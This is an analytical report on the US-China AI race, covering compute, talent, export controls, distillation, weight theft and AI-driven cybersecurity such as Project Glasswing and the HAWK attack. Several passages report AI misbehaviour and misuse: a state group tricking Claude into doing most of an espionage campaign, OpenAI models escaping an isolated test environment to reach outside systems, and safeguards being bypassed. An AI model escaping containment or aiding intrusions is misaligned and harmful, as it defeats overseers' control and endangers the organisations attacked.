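| Synthetic data (text and tasks that models generate) | Large amounts of practice, especially where software can check the answers | Only if rivals can't get an equally good generating model | Developers' terms of use |
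| Industrial and robotic data | Running factories and training robots | Yes, more easily than the others | Trade secrets and export rules |

Copyright hampers American developers more than Chinese ones. In mid-2025 ARI counted at least 47 American lawsuits over training data and around five Chinese ones, and it expects the Communist Party could end the Chinese cases if it wanted to. But lawsuits mostly cost money, and American developers have far more of it than Chinese developers do. Copyright would become a serious handicap only if courts stopped American developers from using material that Chinese developers could still use freely.

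Privacy law affects user data most. China has over a billion internet users and the United States has 316 million, but American platforms collect data from almost every country, helped by agreements on data transfers with the European Union and Britain. China requires prior government approval to export data that affects national security, the economy or public health. It can therefore keep much of this data at home, but American companies can also keep their chat logs private.

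ARI also points to China's 700 million surveillance cameras and its national database of genetic and medical records. These could help train systems for facial recognition or biology, but they are unlikely to improve a model's mathematics or programming, so they add little to a lead in general-purpose AI. Industrial data looks like China's best long-term advantage, because China has the world's largest manufacturing sector and data on how factory robots move can't be downloaded from the web. This advantage would matter most if AI leadership came to depend on robots.

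The data that most improves reasoning is hard to treat as a separate national resource. Companies use capital and talent to obtain expert-written tasks, and compute and a good model to make synthetic data. A country that leads in those inputs can produce much of the data it needs. It is harder to turn a large stock of data, such as surveillance footage, into the other inputs, such as chip factories.

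### What better methods are worth

Know-how includes everything from published algorithms to an engineer's sense of which training run is about to go wrong. Algorithmic progress is the easiest part to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts models that took different tests on one scale and estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result achieved today would take about a sixth of the compute a year from now. Such estimates tend to count as algorithmic progress any gains that extra compute can't explain, including gains from cleaner data.

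The sixfold rate implies that a follower can wait out a shortage of training compute. With a ninth of the leader's compute and access to the same methods, it could match today's best model in about 15 months:

12 × ln 9 / ln 6 ≈ 15

If its training budget also grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have, efficiency and budget together would grow 15-fold (6 × 2.5) and the wait would fall to about 10 months. For two laboratories whose compute differs by a factor of 3.5, as Parrack estimates, the wait would be five to six months. Getting each method three months late would add about two months. These results are close to the measured lags, though some of the agreement may be luck, because public models don't all use as much compute as their developers could afford.

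Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a reason for that caution in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. Kaplan can see Anthropic's records, which almost nobody else can, so his account is better evidence than any outside estimate, but it covers only one company.

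China has enough chips for a training run of that size. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger ran at 40 per cent of that speed, they would finish 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks:

10²⁶ / (81,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3.1 million seconds

In practice, Huawei's less mature software would slow training. Still, if chips for the final training run were the only obstacle, Chinese laboratories should already have caught up.

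They probably lack the compute for everything that comes before the final run. Anthropic argues that better methods come from experiments, which take chips. This fits Kaplan's account well, and he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A laboratory may test hundreds of ideas to find a few that work, and some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one. So most of the growth in capabilities can come from algorithmic progress, much of which itself depends on compute.

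However, the follower doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments. AI Futures Project points out that laboratories learn each other's methods by reading published papers and the documents that accompany new models, using the models, and hiring each other's staff. A government could order stricter secrecy, but if it confined researchers to a military base without phones, many would resign. Know-how is therefore the major input that a leader is least able to keep to itself, even though it may contribute the most to progress.

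### Can people make up for chips?

Whether extra talent can make up for a shortage of compute depends on how the two combine. Suppose the leader has one unit of each and its research output is one. If output is the square root of compute times talent, a country with a ninth of the compute needs nine times the talent to match the leader, because √(1/9 × 9) = 1. If output depends only on the scarcest input, that country produces a ninth as much however many people it hires. The table adds two more rules. Greenblatt's exponents for software progress give talent slightly more weight than compute, so a shortage of chips reduces output slightly less than under the square-root rule. Under the harmonic mean, 2 / (1/compute + 1/talent), a shortage reduces output more than under the square-root rule but less than under the scarcest-input rule.

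| How inputs combine | Output with a ninth of the compute and equal talent | Talent needed to draw level |
|---|---|---|
| compute^0.45 × talent^0.55 | 37% | 6 times |
| √(compute × talent) | 33% | 9 times |
| Harmonic mean | 20% | No amount; output never exceeds 22% |
| Scarcest input | 11% | No amount |

China has far less than six or nine times America's talent. Its advantage in the NeurIPS count is 1.2 to 1, which under the square-root rule raises its output only from 33 to 37 per cent of America's. ARI's view that AI systems are "only as strong as their weakest input" corresponds to the strictest rule. If it were literally true, China's strengths in talent and energy wouldn't make up for its lack of chips at all.

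AI Futures Project accepts, for the sake of argument, that China might one day have two to four times America's talent, but thinks compute would still be decisive. Its main evidence is a model of AI-driven research in which the number of researchers grows a thousandfold, all as good as the best humans, while compute stays fixed, and progress becomes only 25 times faster. It concludes that a two- to fourfold advantage "barely even registers" by comparison. It also thinks the United States is probably ahead in methods, partly because later analysis put DeepSeek's real costs at about $1.6 billion rather than the $6 million in early reports.

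That conclusion is too strong. If a thousandfold increase gives a 25-fold speed-up, the exponent is about 0.47 (ln 25 / ln 1,000), close to the square-root rule. Four times the talent would then make research about 1.9 times as fast, the same speed-up Parrack thinks an American laboratory gets from 3.5 times the compute. The true effect could be smaller, because the model's researchers are better than today's as well as more numerous. It could also be larger, because the first extra researchers should help more than the last.

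AI Futures Project also notes that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on staff. If some of that compute serves customers, the ratio exaggerates how much more the company values research compute than staff.

A stronger case for China is that it has many good laboratories. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American companies competing at the frontier are mostly just three, while dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips, which DeepSeek had earlier failed to do with a model of its own. Gul argues that one or two Chinese companies can falter and the country will still be able to compete.

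Having many laboratories can also help with discovery. For example, if three laboratories each had a 30 per cent chance of finding an important method, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Twelve weaker laboratories with a 10 per cent chance each would do slightly better, at 72 per cent. But this works only if they try different things and share what they find. Open-weight releases help with sharing, while fierce competition probably leads to a lot of duplicated work.

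Spreading compute across twelve small laboratories may also mean that none of them finds the decisive ideas, if those ideas show their value only in large experiments. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that DeepSeek had barely 1 per cent of the world's advanced compute, against about 15 per cent for Google. Some of Gul's evidence is also about popularity. LongCat reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose models for their price as well as their ability.

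The Chinese record fits a middle position, in which talent can probably make up for a moderate shortage of chips but not a severe one. China has between a ninth and a fifth of America's compute, yet its models trail by only a few months. If the scarcest input determined output, the gap should be wider, unless copying explains most of China's progress. American visa rules that lead gifted researchers to stay in Beijing therefore work against export controls, because they give China more of the input that can best replace the chips Washington is withholding.

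### Europe's missing inputs

Europe has some inputs that China would like to have, including the lithography company ASML, good universities, rich customers and large manufacturers with industrial data. Yet *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that European models were six to 12 months behind the frontier. Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure, its start-ups attract a small share of global AI funding, and its electricity costs much more than America's.

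Epoch AI's figure of 72 per cent for the United States gives it about 14 times Europe's compute. Under the square-root rule, Europe would need 14 times America's talent to keep up. If budgets grow 2.5-fold a year, the waiting-time calculation gives a lag of about 12 months, at the top of the range Negele and colleagues report.

Europe can't make up the difference with talent, because many of its researchers leave. Carnegie finds that 60 per cent of European-origin NeurIPS authors work in Europe, a lower retention rate than America's, South Korea's or, now, China's. ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of its ranking of top institutions. Researchers tend to go where they can get chips, money and good colleagues, so a shortage of compute or capital gradually leads to a shortage of talent. China, by contrast, has kept more of its graduates as its laboratories have improved. The simple formulas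 don't account for this because they treat talent as fixed.

ASML doesn't solve the problem either. The Dutch government can block exports of the company's lithography machines, but Europe has few factories that could use them to make leading AI chips. Europe could threaten to withhold the machines unless it gets access to American compute, but it relies on the United States for military protection. Negele and colleagues conclude that Europe has only limited leverage, and that on its present course it may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation.

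## What happened when access was restricted or copied

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, and four years later the best Chinese models were still only a few months behind. Some people conclude that the restrictions failed, others that China would have caught up without them. We can't observe those years under different rules, so the best substitute is a natural experiment, which compares what happened before and after a sudden policy change or surprising release. These comparisons are rough, because chip rules, AI methods and Beijing's own policies all changed at about the same time.

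### Four years of export controls

The sequence below comes mostly from the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), written for members of Congress.

| Date | US action | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designs the A800 and H800, with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Restricts the A800 and H800 | Nvidia designs the H20 |
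| December 2024 | Restricts high-bandwidth memory and more equipment, and blacklists 140 more firms | Chinese firms draw on their stockpiles |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and closed models' weights | The Trump administration announces in May that it will rescind the rule |
| April 2025 | Blocks the H20 | Washington reverses this in the summer for 15% of the proceeds; Beijing then raises security concerns about the chip |
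| November 2025 | Reportedly refuses a licence for the B30, a newer chip for China | Nvidia's newest generation stays off limits |
| January 2026 | Allows sales of the H200, case by case, for 25% of the proceeds | Beijing holds up deliveries |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres | Beijing warns of countermeasures |

The early rules defined banned chips by their performance, so Nvidia kept designing chips just below the limit. It may have done so again in September 2026 with the RTX Pro 5500, a workstation chip that can also run AI. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered up to 3 million.

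The United States and China have also bargained over the controls. In late 2025 China slowed its exports of rare-earth magnets. The United States then suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed firms, and China suspended its own new export regime.

The H200 could have been the most informative reversal. The chips are made in Taiwan but must pass through the United States for testing, where the government collects its 25 per cent as an import tariff. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) finds the arrangement legally doubtful, since Congress has banned fees for export licences and the Constitution bans export taxes. But chip companies have little reason to sue, because they could lose their licences if they won.

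Nvidia had sold no H200 chips to China two months after President Trump approved the sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May, the US government had cleared ten Chinese buyers. In November, an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting the Chinese government's permission to enter the mainland. ChinaTalk estimates that they would have added about a third to the computing power physically in China. So some of China's chip shortage is the Chinese government's choice, and we still don't know what Chinese laboratories would have done with a large legal supply of H200s.

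### Signs that the controls hurt

In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told senators to ask where China would be without the controls, however imperfect they had been. That is the right question, although Chhabra works for Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers.

Chinese executives have often said that chips hold them back. In 2024, before DeepSeek was famous, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the chip ban and had never been money. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting export-controlled American chips "huge, really huge". In November 2026, Tencent said its next model would be late, and Alibaba said its cloud business would grow more slowly until 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). The same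 month, DeepSeek reportedly capped free users' daily use and cut off long conversations to save computing power (Lim, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*, 2026).

These statements deserve some weight, since large companies don't usually publicise their own delays. But executives who want the controls lifted have a reason to stress the harm, and a shortage isn't proof that the controls caused it. Advanced chips have been scarce everywhere, and any popular free service may have to limit how much people use it.

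A rough calculation suggests how large the effect might be. Nvidia used to earn 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue in China and other restricted countries, while Epoch AI puts China's current share of the world's AI compute at about 10 per cent. Suppose the controls have halved the compute of a Chinese laboratory. If methods improve sixfold a year and training budgets grow 2.5-fold, it reaches any given result about three months later than it would have:

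12 × ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 3

If the controls had cut China's compute to a quarter, the delay would be six months. An effect of three to six months is as large as most estimates of the whole gap, so the controls could have made a real difference even if they left China close behind. The assumption that they halved China's compute is weak, because without controls China might have bought far more chips as the AI boom grew, or Beijing might have steered its companies towards Huawei anyway.

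### Signs that China adapted

Restrictions also give Chinese companies a reason to find substitutes. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) expect the latest curbs to reduce supply in the short term but strengthen Beijing's drive for its own advanced chips. The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

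A market share can rise without growth in production. If Chinese firms sell one million chips and foreign firms sell three million, the domestic share is 25 per cent. If foreign sales then fall to one million, the domestic share rises to 50 per cent, although China makes no more chips than before and has half as many to use.

Trade in chipmaking equipment is better evidence of adaptation. American equipment exports to China fell from a peak of $6.8 billion in 2021 to $2.3 billion in 2025. Yet China's total equipment imports rose from $34.7 billion in 2022 to $50.4 billion in 2025, as it bought more from Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore and others. The figures may overstate the American drop because they exclude what American firms sell through third countries. China also now requires companies that build or expand chip factories to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers.

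It's hard to say how much of this the controls caused. China adopted its national semiconductor policy in 2014, and Anthropic argues that the big state investments came years before the restrictions. But that policy couldn't make AI companies prefer Huawei's chips while they could still buy Nvidia's. The controls probably helped Huawei most by giving it customers who had no alternative. So far, Huawei makes about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

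### DeepSeek in 2025

DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a poor test of the controls, though many people took it as proof that they had failed. DeepSeek says it trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s in under two months, and Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until autumn 2023. R1 therefore shows what a very good team could do with chips the first round of controls allowed.

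DeepSeek's work is some evidence that scarcity encourages efficiency. The links between its H800 chips were slow, so its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage the traffic between chips. They might have worked on efficiency anyway, as American laboratories do even though they have far more compute. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American laboratories could use them on much larger numbers of chips. If both sides adopt the methods, AI becomes cheaper, but the gap doesn't necessarily narrow.

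DeepSeek's later record fits the view that a shortage of chips was holding it back. For the rest of 2025 it mostly released improved versions of the same generation, and V4 did not appear until April 2026. In between, it failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. According to US government and media reports that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek then trained its latest model on American chips that are banned from sale to China. With an unrestricted supply of Nvidia chips, it would presumably have skipped the attempt with Huawei's. But V4 Pro was only about two months behind the frontier when it came out, so any delay to DeepSeek set China back less than the long wait suggests.

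### Kimi K3 and the chips abroad

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably to train its models. Moonshot may also have used about 20,000 H200s through an agreement with Alibaba. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire puts China six to eight months behind and concludes that it is keeping that position by becoming more dependent on American technology.

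If so, Moonshot's success is weak evidence of what a Chinese laboratory can do without foreign chips. But McGuire and Anthropic's explanation is hard to refute, because it counts a strong Chinese model as evidence of a loophole and a weak one as evidence that the controls work. It needs a prediction that could turn out wrong.

Until November 2026, the biggest gap in the controls was that they didn't clearly stop Chinese-headquartered companies from renting time on advanced chips that someone else owned. These companies needed a licence to receive such chips even outside China, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control office, reminded exporters in May. The Diffusion Rule would have covered rentals too. While Washington neither enforced nor replaced it, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centres used by Chinese AI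 companies, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

Renting and smuggling can overlap. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, reportedly supplied $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to data centres in Southeast Asia that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent used. The *New York Times* also reported allegations that one of Megaspeed's executives helped send restricted chips to China itself. Megaspeed says it complies with the law. Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, though trade records reportedly show later shipments to firms linked to Megaspeed. In a separate case, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

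The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for chips going to any foreign data centre that will supply "significant volumes" of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies. Data centres already supplying such volumes have 90 days to get a licence. Most shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now also need licences, though American companies are exempt from this country requirement if they report what they do.

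The threshold for some kinds of access is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). An H100 has nearly 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about ten years on that many. The exemption for systems that recommend videos or products is more likely to be a weakness than the threshold, because the same chips can train a language model and an inspector would have to tell the two uses apart.

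The loophole explanation can now be tested. If it is right, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each major model is three months behind when released, moving from six-month to 12-month intervals would raise Moonshot's average lag from six months to nine. Smaller updates would reduce both figures, and Moonshot is only one of China's laboratories.

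Anthropic expects a lead of 12 to 24 months if Washington closes the loopholes. On the waiting-time arithmetic, a lead that long would require China to lose nearly all its foreign compute. With 25 times as much compute as Chinese laboratories, roughly the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's, American laboratories would lead by 14 months if Chinese training budgets kept growing 2.5-fold a year and by 22 months if they didn't grow. The gap in compute would reach that size only gradually, because China would keep the chips it has.

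### What distillation can copy

Distillation saves a developer much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. It is a standard technique, and American laboratories use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

American companies allege that Chinese developers do this on a huge scale. McGuire describes hundreds of thousands or even millions of queries to a single model, and Anthropic says Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to get around its restrictions. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has called the practice theft of intellectual property.

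In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's output, but had collected web pages that contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. McGuire points out that K3 often calls itself Claude and writes rather like Claude Fable, but a model could also pick up these habits by accident, because the web contains a lot of Claude's writing. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and then withdrew it for almost three weeks, which left Moonshot less than a month to copy it before announcing K3. If Moonshot distilled Claude, it probably relied mostly on earlier versions. The companies' account records would be stronger evidence than K3's style.

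The R1 paper also compares distillation with trial-and-error learning. DeepSeek used each method to train the same small model from Alibaba. The model scored 47 per cent on a mathematics competition after learning by trial and error, and 72.6 per cent after learning from R1's worked solutions. R1 itself scored 79.8 per cent, so distillation closed more than three-quarters of the gap. On graduate-level science questions, the model scored 55 per cent with trial and error and 62.1 per cent with distillation, against R1's 71.5 per cent, so distillation closed less than half of the gap.

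Those are favourable conditions, because DeepSeek could use R1's full reasoning, whereas American companies mostly hide their models' reasoning from customers. A developer also needs a good model to start from and enough chips to train it, so McGuire thinks distillation can replace only part of the training process. Distillation is also a poor way to overtake anyone, because the model being copied has to exist first.

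It is harder to estimate how many months distillation saves. The waiting-time calculation, which allows for learning new methods late, puts a typical Chinese laboratory seven or eight months behind, but recent Chinese models have been only two to six months behind. Distillation could explain roughly the whole difference of one to six months at most, and some of it is presumably due to rented chips, good engineering and benchmarks that overstate the models' abilities.

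American laboratories tightened access to their models just as Washington tightened access to chips, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will therefore be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

### Stolen weights and published weights

Stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters) gives the thief the model itself, while distillation copies its behaviour imperfectly. In 2024, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* listed 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, from bribing staff to breaking into its suppliers. It proposed five levels of security, the highest meant to withstand the most capable states, and concluded that no developer could reach that level soon.

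Attackers have gained better tools since then. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tricked Claude into doing 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work against about 30 organisations, and broke into a few of them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment it thought was isolated and had reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

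The size of the models makes them somewhat harder to steal. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each. If a developer limited outgoing traffic to one megabit a second, a thief would need about 130 days to copy the model, and it might well be outdated by then. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data in 2025, though a corrupt insider with physical access might get around them.

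Stealing a model would also gain China less than it would have in 2024, because Chinese laboratories can now build nearly comparable models themselves. A stolen model would close the gap only temporarily, unless it was the kind of automated researcher that Aschenbrenner worried about. Victims may not notice a theft and thieves have no reason to announce one, so the public record is a poor guide to how often it happens.

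Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, which others would otherwise have to steal. This does little for the leading developer, but it lets everyone else start from the best published model. It has probably helped Chinese laboratories learn from one another, and it gives other countries a model only months old without the cost of training one. It is unclear whether those countries would otherwise have paid for American models or gone without.

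Nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to the United States' attempt in the 1990s to restrict exports of strong encryption, which it largely gave up by 2000 because the knowledge and software had spread. In July 2026, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, urged the US government not to restrict open-weight models too early. But people who download weights also need hardware that can run them. K3 is too big for an ordinary computer, and McGuire says nearly all the chips that can run it are American.

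### When governments cut off the models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Reports suggest officials acted because someone had found a way around the safeguards, exposing the models' ability to find and exploit software flaws.

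Two weeks later the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and some trusted partners from the order for Mythos, the more restricted model. Fable returned internationally on 1 July with tighter safeguards. The order forced businesses that had built the models into their work to stop in the middle of tasks, but we can't know whether it prevented attackers from doing serious damage in those 19 days.

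The order made a theoretical dependence real for America's allies. Lawyers described it as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running model rather than shipments of chips or weights. The US government published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. President Macron of France warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight.

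Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and that possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. A lead in distribution therefore gives a government a way to coerce other countries, but each time it does so, it gives them a reason to find another supplier. That weakens the claim that a leader's rules would last for decades. But building a frontier model costs so much that many allies may keep using the leader's even if they object.

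Chinese open-weight models are the obvious fallback if other countries restrict access to theirs, but Beijing can restrict technology too. In April 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Singapore-based AI company with Chinese roots. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, which the Congressional Research Service says include large models, agents and some chip designs.

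China's draft export rules would cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). They would exempt technology that is already public, so countries that have downloaded K3 could keep it. Open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and China's commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But the draft would give Beijing more say over what Chinese companies publish next. Anthropic had already noticed in May that some of them were keeping their best models private. Downloading a model protects users from being cut off, but at the current pace of progress the model falls well behind the frontier within a year.

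## Whether a model lead turns into economic and military power

The best model gives a country more power only if it lets people do something valuable that they couldn't do with a rival's slightly older one. Cybersecurity comes closest to a test of this. In April 2026 one American company had a model well ahead of the rest at finding software flaws. It gave the model to a small group of mostly American organisations and barred Chinese and Russian firms. Outsiders can use the record of published flaws to check how much early access helped.

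### What early access to Mythos Preview was worth

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, its programme for giving defenders early access. About 50 organisations took part at first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. With a short instruction, they could have the model do work that used to take a skilled researcher weeks. It would read a program's code, pick out places where it might fail, test them and return a report with a working exploit.

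Anthropic said the project would help give defenders a "durable advantage". Its May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Those totals don't show how many flaws the partners would have found anyway. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 Glasswing firms with Chinese technology firms, which had Chinese AI models but could never get Mythos Preview. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month. If early access had made no difference, the ratio between the two groups' published flaws should have stayed about the same. High-impact flaws rose about two and a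 half times, and the Glasswing firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before.

The effect on attacks is harder to see. The share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. By Mosk's figures, the Glasswing firms used to publish about 340 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9 per cent, within three months. If the firms publish two thirds more flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 1.1 per cent without anyone being safer, as Mosk acknowledges. Attackers weren't yet using the extra flaws. Any benefit from removing them should appear later, because attackers had probably prepared most of their 2026 exploits before the launch.

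Anthropic chose the participants, promised up to $100 million in free usage, and works in a country where firms can also use other strong models. Mosk therefore measures the value of a whole package of American AI compared with Chinese AI, not of one model. It is still the best available evidence that a lead of some months can change what firms achieve.

Some of the benefit reached firms without access. Independent researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, suddenly had to compete with the Glasswing firms' own AI-assisted teams. According to Mosk, a researcher who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. These researchers also found more flaws in Chinese products, though few researchers worked on those. Microsoft's fixes to Windows also reach its customers in China.

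Mythos Preview's lead over other American developers was short. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites AISI's finding that by 30 April a second developer's model had scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level cyber tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview remained ahead at building exploits, scoring 57.2 on ExploitBench against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

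Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which are often maintained by volunteers. By late May the company had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

The backlog then grew. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger by early November, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since early September, the ledger had gained almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

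VulnCheck overstates the problem when it calls this "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger covers only open-source findings and omits what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. But VulnCheck is right about where the bottleneck is. Businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on sale, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. So a good organisation can easily achieve more with the second-best model than an overstretched one can with the best.

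### HAWK

Mythos Preview could also find weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message or file. It was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review in a contest run by NIST, the US standards agency.

HAWK relies on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Researchers had already proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the grid would make an attack possible, but nobody knew whether HAWK's grid had one that an attacker could find until Mythos Preview found it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how one AI agent dismissed the idea as infeasible before another made it work. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and the researcher who supervised it wasn't an expert on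 lattices.

The attack halves HAWK's effective key size. For the smallest version, recovering a secret key is now expected to take 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to be as secure as its designers intended, and short keys were much of its appeal. The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

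The same announcement included a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), an outside commentary, calls the two results "very different in quality". The AES attack is far from practical. Mythos Preview took about a week to find it, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to be confident that it was right.

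Nobody was using the HAWK signature scheme yet, so nobody could have gained from breaking it. Anthropic told the designers in June and made the result public in July, after giving the US government an advance copy. Every country choosing a signature scheme can benefit. The result would have helped one country far more if its rival had already been using HAWK to protect communications and the discoverer had told only its own government. So a lead in models can produce an intelligence advantage, but only if those who hold the lead keep the flaws they find secret instead of getting them fixed. Outsiders probably wouldn't hear about it.

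### Attackers with cheap models

The feared wave of attacks had not come by late September 2026. Martin (2026) reported then, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September. Attackers were combining freely available hacking tools with cheap open-weight models, or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers.

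These attackers didn't need frontier models. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. AI mainly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) describes a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of two American models from late 2025. Uren thinks an open-weight model running on the hacker's own machine could now do the same, so restricting frontier models achieves little against everyday crime.

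Newer open-weight models can do more. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and attack six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to find the flaw, so the defenders' advantage depends on how quickly users get the update.

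A rough calculation shows how much the speed of patching matters. Open-weight models became able to build complete exploits about five months, or 150 days, after Mythos Preview did. If a company takes the usual 90 days to fix a flaw and users take another 30 to install the update, only flaws found in the first month are closed before open-weight models catch up. If the fix takes two weeks, which was Anthropic's average for serious flaws, and users take two more, all flaws found in the first four months are closed by then. The lead therefore gave a lot of protection to a firm that updates its products automatically and almost none to a hospital that runs old software.

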